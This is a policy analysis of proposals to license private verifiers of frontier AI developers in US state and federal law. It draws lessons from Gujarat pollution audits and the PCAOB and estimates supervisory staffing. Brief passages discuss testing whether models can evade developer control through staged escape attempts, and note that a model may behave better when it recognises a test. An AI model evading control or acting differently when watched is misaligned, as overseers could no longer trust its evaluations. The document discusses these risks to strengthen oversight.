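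Brundage and colleagues want broader audits that examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. These audits would cover model theft and social harms such as addiction to AI, as well as misuse and unintended behaviour. In January, they placed the best existing practice at the lowest of four levels of assurance and recommended that the leading developers soon move to the second, where auditors rely less on the company's own statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

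METR took a small step in this direction by checking 100 random messages to test whether OpenAI had handed over a complete set of transcripts. But the team still relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

For now, Charnock and colleagues recommend only the steps up to the developer's board, leaving out the final step of going to a government body. They expect that step to be hard to establish while participation is voluntary, because a developer that dislikes the idea can decline to host evaluators.

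## The proposal to license private verifiers in the United States

METR can work inside a developer only by invitation, and no public body checks how well it does the work. A bill proposed by two members of Congress would change both by requiring the largest developers to hire a federally licensed private verifier. The bill's term for these verifiers is independent verification organisations (IVOs).

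### From regulatory markets to SB 813

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. Under their proposal, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and requires companies to buy oversight from private regulators. The government licenses those regulators and checks whether they achieve the outcome. The regulators work out the detailed methods and compete for customers.

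*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. A developer could choose to have a government-authorised private body check whether it met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims (civil suits over injury or damage) when customers misused its models. Several of these bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

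Ball was then a fellow at the nonprofit Fathom. An analysis for the California Legislature lists Fathom as the source of SB 813, California's bill on IVOs. The January 2026 version of the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. According to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, in August legislators removed the commission and the plan for the state to write safety standards.

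Governor Newsom signed a pared-down version of the bill on 9 September. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive. IVOs will report to the state every year on their methods and funding, but they don't have to hand over their audits. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

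The 2028 deadline falls on the day Illinois's audit duty begins, so an Illinois developer that wants a California-designated auditor might have to hire its first auditor before California has designated any.

Virginia acted earlier, but its law only requires a legislative commission to study the IVO framework. Fathom (2026) welcomed Virginia in April as the first state to advance the framework through legislation. Legilist's *SB 384* (2026) marks the bill as enacted but summarizes it as a licensing scheme, apparently because the summary describes an earlier version.

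So no state appears to have enacted the full scheme, in which the government licenses verifiers and developers have to hire them.

### Section 112 of the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would have made verification compulsory. Section 112 puts the director of CAISI in charge of licensing verifiers.

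An applicant has to submit a plan listing the benchmarks and methods it would use to judge a developer's safety framework, monitoring and safeguards, and to check that the developer complies with the law. The plan also covers how the applicant would verify that developers had fixed any problems, and how it would keep its methods up to date.

Before granting a licence, the director has to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The director must also find that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the models the applicant audits, for each of three categories of risk:

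- a model helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a model carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or assault, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

A risk counts as catastrophic if more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury, or if the damage could exceed $1 billion.

The draft defines mitigation as "acceptable" if it makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This very lenient standard could allow risks that few people would call acceptable. If a verifier only compares expected values, a model with expected benefits of $100 billion passes even with a one-in-twenty chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $50 billion. Verifiers would also disagree widely about the benefits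 and the risk, and a developer would prefer a verifier that was optimistic about the benefits.

The director would write the conflict-of-interest rules, which must cover a verifier's funding and revenue and require the verifier to check its staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The draft doesn't specify which ties are too close, so whether METR's free use of developers' models would disqualify it depends on the director's rules.

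A large developer would have to hire an IVO within a year of the law's enactment and be audited every six months. The IVO would judge both whether the developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. An Illinois auditor could pass Tarn, the invented developer, even though its threshold for biological risk was too high, whereas an IVO would have to report the threshold as a deficiency.

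The developer must give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer can impose security and confidentiality rules, but they must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If a restriction materially limits what the IVO can see, the IVO must describe the restriction in its report.

The director receives the report directly and has two powers that Illinois lacks: requesting the unredacted version and supporting materials, and ordering another audit to reproduce a finding.

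However, as Transformer pointed out, a developer wouldn't have to follow the IVO's recommendations. The developer would have to tell the director what it planned to do, and the IVO would give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. A developer that refused access or hired no IVO could face fines of up to $1 million a day, but section 112 sets no penalty for having an inadequate framework.

The director must revoke an IVO's licence if:

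- its plan was materially misleading, or it strays so far from the plan that it can't do its job;
- it loses its independence from the AI industry;
- models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation;
- advances in technology make its methods obsolete;
- it fails to meet its other obligations, or the director finds for another reason that it can't do the work.

The section would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. If the first audit took place at the end of the first year, each developer would have been audited only four or five times by the expiry date.

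### The FRONTIER Act and its status

Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 23 July they introduced the parts on frontier safety as the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925.

The bill moves licensing from CAISI's director to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Only "very large" developers would need an IVO. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A lower tier would need only a yearly compliance audit, a requirement worded very similarly to Illinois's. IVOs could subcontract specialised work, so a general audit firm could bring in a group like SecureBio for the biological tests. IVOs' assessments would also cover models that a developer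 uses only internally.

The bill is also fairer to verifiers. An independent verification organisation (IVO) could keep its licence after a model failed if the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | Section 112 of the draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire a verifier? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Yes, with audits every six months | Very large developers must, with reports at least every six months |
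| Who approves the verifier? | Nobody | Government Operations Agency, if the verifier applies | CAISI's director | Under secretary of commerce |
| Must the verifier judge whether the framework is adequate? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the government demand the unredacted report? | Not under the Act | No | Yes | Yes |
| Status | Law | Law | Never introduced as one bill | In committee |

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November. By 29 November the sponsors were rewriting the bill and had published a new summary but not the new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

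If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But President Trump has ruled out federal regulation, and those majorities are too small to override a veto without Republican votes.

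### What the licensor has to know

The director's finding about adequacy is the hardest part of section 112. Suppose an applicant plans to test whether models can evade control by staging 200 escape attempts per model. If a model would succeed once in every 1,000 attempts on average, 200 attempts have only about an 18 percent chance of producing at least one escape. The applicant would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance. The director also has to know what escape rate would be dangerous, whether the staged attempts resemble real ones, and whether the model can tell that it is being tested.

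The director also has to judge the plan's biological uplift studies and its tests of hacking ability, each of which requires different specialists. To find serious mistakes in all three parts of the plan, the director's staff would need roughly the same expertise as the applicant's. The FRONTIER Act drops the words "each category", but its definition of catastrophic risk still includes all three categories, so the work is probably about the same.

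Revoking a licence could be harder. One ground for revocation is that models the IVO verified have failed to reach acceptable levels of mitigation. To establish this, the licensor would have to test some of the models, order another assessment or wait for an accident. Another ground is that an IVO's methods have become obsolete, so the licensor's staff would have to keep up with research on evaluations after issuing the licence.

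To license a verifier, the director would have to find its plan adequate "to ensure" acceptable mitigation. That finding would be hard to justify for any evaluator working today, so an honest director might not be able to license anyone. Brundage and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to rule out serious deception by a developer, and METR could not be sure that the model reading its transcripts was truthful.

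Under the draft, if the director refused every application, large developers could not obey the law, so they would press the director to approve somebody. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by starting the duty a year after the first IVO with spare capacity is licensed, but if the under secretary never licenses one, the duty never starts. In practice the licensor would probably approve the best available methods and tighten the requirements later. That seems reasonable, as long as the public doesn't take the licence to mean that a verified model is safe.

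The Business Software Alliance made a related complaint about SB 813, which doesn't require an IVO to have any minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. Section 112 has the same weakness, because it requires a finding of adequacy but lets the director decide how to test for adequacy.

Both federal texts allow panels of outside experts on particular risks to advise on licences. These panels would help, but they would recruit from the same small field as the applicants and the developers. CAISI would both test models and oversee verifiers, a double role that Kalkar and colleagues oppose. The draft seems right to combine the two roles, because running tests maintains the skills CAISI's staff would need to license verifiers.

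Licensing should still need fewer people than direct inspection, because the IVOs would do the months of work inside each company. The savings don't come from having fewer organisations to supervise. If six very large developers hired five IVOs between them, the licensor would supervise five organisations instead of six.

The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, plus fees from IVOs and large developers, and removed the limit of 15 experts on special pay. CAISI's current appropriation is $10 million, and the separate bill that a House committee approved in June would authorise $20 million. Without the larger budget, CAISI would have too few staff for the very demanding work a licensing law would give it.

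### Speed, pay and competing methods

Supporters' main argument is that testing methods change too quickly for legislation. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. An IVO could adopt a better test without waiting for Congress. This is an advantage, though the licensor could slow the adoption of new tests by insisting on approving every change to a plan.

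Ball argues that a central government regulator would be unlikely to adapt quickly enough. Private bodies can also offer salaries the government can't. Because there are few frontier developers, he thinks the law can reach them without a massive near-term increase in the state's capacity. He adds that companies risk breaking antitrust law when they share safety information directly with each other, so a private overseer could act as a go-between.

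The argument for competition is weaker. If several IVOs use different methods, one may find a danger that the others miss, and the licensor can learn which methods work. But IVOs compete for developers' business, which may reward leniency. Both federal texts let the developer pick its IVO, and section 112 doesn't stop the developer from switching to a more lenient one.

Fathom replies that the government can revoke a licence when a verifier's work is inadequate. The FRONTIER Act also requires the IVO to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't quietly ask for changes to a finished report. These are good safeguards if the licensor reads the reports closely enough to notice leniency, and evidence from older audit markets suggests that supervision can improve auditors' work. Congress could go further than either text by having the licensor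 assign IVOs to developers or pay IVOs from a common fund.

All this would be harder in a market with few buyers and sellers. Perhaps half a dozen companies would count as very large developers, and an IVO with two equal clients would lose half its income if one left. It would also have to prove its independence from the industry that provides nearly all its income. If only three IVOs had licences, the licensor might hesitate to revoke one, because that IVO's clients would have trouble finding a replacement.

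The FRONTIER Act seems to have been written with this problem in mind. It would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence. The yearly audits of smaller developers could also give verifiers other customers. But the report would only identify a shortage of verifiers, not fix it, and training more evaluators takes years.

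Politicians could capture the scheme as easily as the industry could. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, and the White House removed a CAISI director this year after four days in the job. An administration that distrusts METR could deny it a licence on the ground that it was too close to Anthropic. METR could presumably challenge the refusal in court, but its competitors would get the work in the meantime. Published criteria and written reasons for each decision would make such abuse easier to spot.

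### Liability and state law

Both federal texts protect licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff has to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules can't be guilty of wilful misconduct. Nobody can sue a licensed IVO for property damage from these catastrophes, even if it was careless.

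The case for some protection is reasonable. A nonprofit with 30 staff could never pay for a $1 billion disaster and probably couldn't buy insurance against one. Without a shield, the most cautious evaluators might stay out of the market. But this shield also removes the threat of a lawsuit over ordinary carelessness, so the licensor would have to do nearly all the work of holding evaluators to account. A cap on damages would protect small evaluators while keeping careless ones liable up to the cap.

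Ball's shield is different because it protects the developer, and only against claims over customers' misuse. It would give developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme, but it would also make a lenient verifier more valuable to them, since the verifier's certificate would bring legal protection as well as good publicity.

The dispute over state law may decide whether any version passes. The June draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The FRONTIER Act is narrower and would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets.

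Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At the same event, Matt Schruers of the technology trade association CCIA argued for one standard that companies could follow in every state. A single standard matters less for frontier AI than in most areas of AI law, because the three states' frontier laws already match closely. The draft also risked leaving states without their own rules while CAISI struggled to license anyone. The FRONTIER Act reduces that risk, because its yearly compliance audits don't depend on licences.

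Trahan's November summary offers a compromise called "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Someone would then have to decide which laws qualify. For example, Illinois can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the FRONTIER Act caps fines for breaking its transparency and audit rules at $1 million per violation but counts each day as a new violation.

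## Evidence from pollution audits in Gujarat and company audits in the United States

Under the American plans to license AI auditors, developers would still choose and pay their auditors, and the government would rely on supervision to keep those auditors honest. Two older audit markets offer some evidence on whether that can work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists ran a randomized experiment that changed how the auditors of polluting factories were chosen and paid. In the United States, a board created by Congress has inspected the auditors of listed companies for more than twenty years.

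### Pollution audits that nobody trusted

In 1995 farmers sued Gujarat's government for letting factories dump effluent into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the state's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to submit an outside audit every year. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board needed information from the audits because it had about 20,000 plants to monitor and too few staff to inspect them all.

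Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution and report to both the plant and the Board. The court had foreseen the conflict of interest and added safeguards. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes them. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

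The safeguards didn't work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. The Board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave most only a cursory look. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the Board wasn't following up on them.

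### The experiment

The researchers worked with the Board and studied all 473 plants that needed a private audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old system. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
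- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants under the old system without warning. Auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, and most of the readings they reported were just below it. The colleges found 59 percent of the plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

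The new rules reduced that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules. The same firms behaved differently under the two systems, so the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 percent. This result is less certain than the one on false reports because it partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the reduction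 was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This makes sense because the Board's penalties gave those plants the most to fear from honest reports. The Board rarely closed a plant or cut off its power for slightly exceeding a limit, but closures and power cuts made up more than 70 percent of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit.

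About 30 percent of plants in both groups filed no audit in a typical year, even though the law allowed the Board to close them for it. Better audits could not help with these plants. Some had shut down or thought they were exempt, but Duflo and colleagues also found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants avoided filing.

### Which of the four changes mattered?

The researchers applied the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed, though the study offers some weaker evidence about the parts.

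| Change | Why it might have helped | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A reputation for leniency no longer wins work | None |
| Flat fee from a central fund | The fee covers real measurements, and the plant can't withhold it | None for the fee alone |
| Rechecks | False readings become risky | Tentative: auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a recent recheck |
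| Pay for accuracy | Honest reporting earns more | Fairly good: reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus began |

The timing of the bonus provides fairly good evidence that it made auditors' reports more accurate. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began at the start of the second, after allowing for the earlier trend. Auditors had apparently still been understating pollution until accuracy affected their pay. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have contributed to the jump.

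Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain why auditors became more honest. A firm working under both systems had the extra income whichever plant it visited, yet it was more honest only at plants under the new rules. Without rechecks, an auditor could have taken the larger fee and invented the readings as before. Higher pay may still have made auditors more afraid of losing the work if a recheck caught them cheating.

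The changes probably depended on one another. Rechecks alone would still have let a plant look for the most lenient auditor who hadn't been caught, and random assignment alone would have let plants keep paying too little for a real audit. Adopting only one of the changes may therefore not produce the full 80 percent reduction.

### The part that Gujarat left out

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors and fixed fees across the state in 2015. J-PAL reports that the Board's software now makes the assignments, so officials can't steer a plant towards a friendly firm.

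The Board's leaders had also approved on-site rechecks in 2012, but these still weren't in place in 2019, according to 3ie. Officials reviewed the audit reports themselves instead. A former official said the Board had adopted the feasible suggestions first and left the rest for later. None of the officials explained the delay, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have caused it.

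Software can assign auditors very cheaply, but rechecks need skilled people to visit plants every year, so it is not surprising that an understaffed regulator postponed them. We can't tell from the experiment how well the scheme works without rechecks, and the researchers measured the full package for only two years. They warned that its effects might fade if, for example, the people doing the rechecks began colluding with the auditors.

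The study tentatively estimates that the full package cost about $1,300 per plant, including pollution reduction, and produced benefits of about $7,300. Even if the benefits estimate is several times too high, the rechecks would have been worth their cost to the state. But the Board would have had to find staff for them, while the benefits went to people living near the factories.

### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the PCAOB

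Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen had approved Enron's accounts while also selling it consulting services, and in 2000 it earned slightly more from the consulting than from the audit. As investigators began looking into Enron, Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it soon stopped auditing public companies. The firm had already collapsed when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

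Later that June, WorldCom, a telecoms company that Andersen had also audited, admitted overstating its earnings by billions of dollars. Until then the accounting profession had largely policed itself, with the big firms reviewing one another's work. Congress responded to the scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) (Dnews, *U.S. Audit Regulator Jim Logothetis Heads to Athens*, 2026).

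The PCAOB is a private nonprofit corporation, but the SEC oversees it. A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit companies listed in the United States, and more than 1,600 have. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects firms' work and investigates misconduct. It can fine firms or bar them from the market.

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Its *Basics of Inspections* explains that inspectors pick most audits because they look risky and the rest at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. Inspectors read the auditor's working papers and interview the people who did the work to judge whether the evidence was good enough to support the opinion, but they don't redo the audit. In 2024 they reviewed more than 900 audits by over 230 firms, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin*.

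The PCAOB publishes a report on each inspection of a firm that audits listed companies. It keeps its criticisms of the firm's internal quality controls secret for a year, and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction by then. This gives firms a good reason to fix the problems, but in the meantime companies and investors may rely on a firm without knowing about its weaknesses.

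The PCAOB gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies and brokers. The 2026 levy was $306 million, of which listed companies paid about $280 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). The total budget was $362 million, about 36 times CAISI's appropriation. The PCAOB spends this on supervising auditors, while the SEC separately supervises the companies they audit.

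### Good results under political pressure

The PCAOB's main published measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion. After two decades of inspections, the PCAOB still put this share at 46 percent across all inspected firms in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. Inspectors deliberately look for risky audits, however, and a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

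The largest firms do better. The Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the US stock market by value. Their combined rate fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 percent to 5 percent over the same two years.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that the latest improvement in these results is suspiciously large. It puts the odds of such an improvement by chance at about 1 in 14,000, so the audits, the choice of audits to inspect or the inspections themselves must have changed. In 2025 the PCAOB published a staff study alongside the better results, but in 2026 it offered no explanation. The four reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, which might mean that firms had successfully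 challenged some draft findings. The article acknowledges that this is speculation, because the law keeps the drafts and any challenges secret.

The next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 percent in 2025, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026), so inspectors clearly hadn't stopped finding faults altogether. But the board or the SEC may still have gone easy on the biggest and most politically influential firms in particular. That leniency would produce the same pattern as better work by the Big Four.

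There are reasons to worry about the PCAOB's independence. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent and required it to cut staff substantially. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent four decades at Ernst & Young. He therefore knows auditing in detail, but he now oversees his former employer.

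The board has since proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Corso 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In November it approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval. In its new five-year plan, the board promises to detect poor audits faster but directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That focus would be a poor rule for AI, because the purpose of testing a dangerous model is to act before it causes damage.

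The PCAOB is outside government and has its own levy but is still exposed to political pressure, which is discouraging for people who hope the same design would protect an AI overseer. The SEC appoints its board and approves its budget and levy. The White House budget office also applied automatic federal spending cuts to it, withholding $20.6 million for 2026, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). A levy means a regulator doesn't have to ask Congress for money each year, but the officials who set the levy can still put pressure on it.

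### Where inspectors could not go

The effect of inspections is hard to measure within the United States because the law applies to every auditor of a listed company. Foreign auditors provide a comparison. Many foreign companies list shares in New York but use an auditor at home, and some governments have refused to let the PCAOB inspect those auditors.

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The pattern held in countries with and without their own audit regulator, so PCAOB inspections seem to have added to the effect of local supervision.

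Governments didn't refuse access at random, and the countries that refused may differ in other ways that affect audits. Auditors may also have issued more warnings because they were more nervous, whether or not the client was really in trouble. But other studies using different methods support the same conclusion.

Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that had no US listing but used an auditor registered with the PCAOB. The PCAOB had no responsibility for these companies' audits, yet the audits improved after it first inspected the auditor. The improvement went beyond any effect from the threat of inspection. Auditors apparently changed how they worked for all their clients. AI regulators would benefit if inspecting an evaluator's work for one developer also improved its work for others.

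*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) compared companies that inspections began to affect at different times. After inspections began, share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings news, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. A fourth study, *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), concluded that inspections prompted auditors to fix faults in how they audit companies' internal controls.

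Together, these studies make a fairly good case that inspection improves audits. They have no figure comparable to Gujarat's 80 percent, because nobody repeated the companies' audits. The researchers had to infer audit quality from warnings, earnings and share prices, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat could take new readings from the same chimneys.

### How far this applies to AI

In Gujarat, the regulator certified pollution auditors, made them rotate and received their reports directly, but these safeguards failed. Illinois's AI audit law includes none of them. Nonprofit AI evaluators may well behave better than cut-price pollution auditors, but Illinois doesn't require developers to hire a nonprofit.

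A concentrated audit market might also help. Duflo and colleagues think auditors have more reason to protect their reputations when there are few of them, but they add that recent American history shows this isn't enough without supervision. Arthur Andersen, which had as much reputation to lose as any auditor in the world, is an example.

Paying evaluators from a common fund would solve only part of the problem, since even METR depends on developers for access. A developer would also have to admit whichever evaluator it was assigned and give it enough time and access to do the work. Otherwise the developer could prevent an evaluator it disliked from testing its models properly, even without controlling the evaluator's fee.

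Random assignment would still be useful with only a few evaluators, because a reputation for leniency would no longer win them work. But AI evaluators are specialists. Assigning a biosecurity group to test whether a model could escape its developer's control would waste time, and a draw limited to biosecurity groups might have only two or three to choose from. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, so longer assignments would make sense, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for auditors who have to learn a client's books.

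Gujarat's rechecks are harder to copy for AI, which has no settled measure of danger. The legal limit for particles in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and the people rechecking their work used the same equipment and procedures. If two teams disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, one may have been better at drawing out the model's abilities. A bonus for matching the recheck could then reward an evaluator for being no more skilled than the team rechecking its work.

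But a model is easier to recheck than a factory in one respect, because its developer can keep an exact copy for a second team to test. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, and its managers can run the filters when they expect an auditor. A model may also behave better if it recognises a test.

If the second team gets the model to do something dangerous that the first team missed, it can demonstrate this to anyone with access, but if it finds nothing, the first team may still have been careless. A regulator could therefore penalise missed dangers more confidently than it could reward clean results, and could ask any evaluator that reports a danger to reproduce it.

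Rechecking only a fraction of evaluations would also reveal little about each evaluator, because there are so few evaluations. A Gujarat audit team with a full load of 15 plants made 45 visits a year, so a one-in-five chance of a recheck meant about nine rechecks. At the same rate, an evaluator that tested four models a year would have a 41 percent chance of having none rechecked that year. The regulator would have to recheck most evaluations to learn much about any one evaluator, and each recheck could take weeks of specialists' time.

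Inspecting evaluators' files, as the PCAOB does with auditors, would take less work and may be a more realistic place to start. An inspector could ask how long the evaluator had access to the model, what it tried and whether that was enough to support its conclusion. Inspectors would need some agreement about how much is enough, which accountants have written down but AI evaluators mostly haven't. Inspections also depend on evaluators keeping files, and Illinois lets a developer stop its auditor from doing so.

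Even an honest evaluation may not change what a developer does. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off power or water to about one in ten of the plants in the study, so the dirtiest plants had good reason to respond when auditors started reporting honestly. An AI developer that risked only Illinois's $1 million fine could accept an accurate, damning report and release the model anyway.

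## How many specialists supervision takes and why governments struggle to hire them

Gujarat's regulator approved rechecks of its auditors but did not carry them out for years, possibly because it had too few people to do them. AI supervisors could find themselves in the same position. Published estimates of how many staff they would need range from about 80 to more than 200, and few include a calculation.

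### Published estimates

The best-known European figure comes from the think tank Pour Demain, which wanted at least 160 people supervising GPAI models by 2030, Christoph reports. Christoph does not explain how Pour Demain reached that number. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight think tanks asked the Commission for 160 staff in an open letter, but they were probably repeating Pour Demain's estimate.

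The independent experts who led the drafting of the GPAI Code of Practice proposed 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had earlier called for more than 200, noting that Britain's AISI then had over 150 staff while the Commission had about 30 working on the Act. The comparison is rough, since AISI does a lot of research that a regulator could leave to others but, unlike a regulator, it doesn't have to defend fines in court.

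The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from around mid-2025, has the most detailed costing. It proposes an enlarged CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 per technical employee, those staff would cost $28 million to $53 million a year, less than half of the running costs. The rest would have to cover computing, security and other staff.

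Security also explains much of the set-up cost. Some tests require the government to hold a copy of the model's weights, which foreign intelligence services would like to steal. The memo recommends a computing site that is cut off from outside networks and can withstand attacks by foreign states. The site could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 200,000 in one of xAI's training clusters. Testers could avoid some of this expense by working on the developer's premises, but would then depend on its equipment.

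The American and European estimates cover different work. The enlarged American centre would test models, do research and warn the president about emergencies, but it wouldn't license verifiers or build legal cases against developers.

### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation shows which assumptions matter most. The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast for any particular agency.

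- Six developers each make four major releases a year.
- Each release takes 30 person-weeks to check. Two testers spend four weeks on each of three subjects (biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and loss of control), and their colleagues spend six person-weeks reading the developer's documents and writing up the results. Four weeks is the same as the 20 business days in the AI Evaluator Forum's standard.
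- Each developer has two outside audits a year, and the supervisor spends ten person-weeks reviewing each one.
- Six serious incidents a year take 20 person-weeks each to investigate. METR spent less than four person-weeks at OpenAI last summer, but it had a narrow set of questions.
- A specialist has 40 working weeks a year after holidays, training and administration.

The releases take 6 × 4 × 30 = 720 person-weeks, the audits 6 × 2 × 10 = 120, and the incidents 6 × 20 = 120. The total is 960 person-weeks, and dividing by 40 gives 24 specialists. If specialists make up about 70 percent of the staff, close to the split the Federation of American Scientists suggests, the supervisor needs about 34 people.

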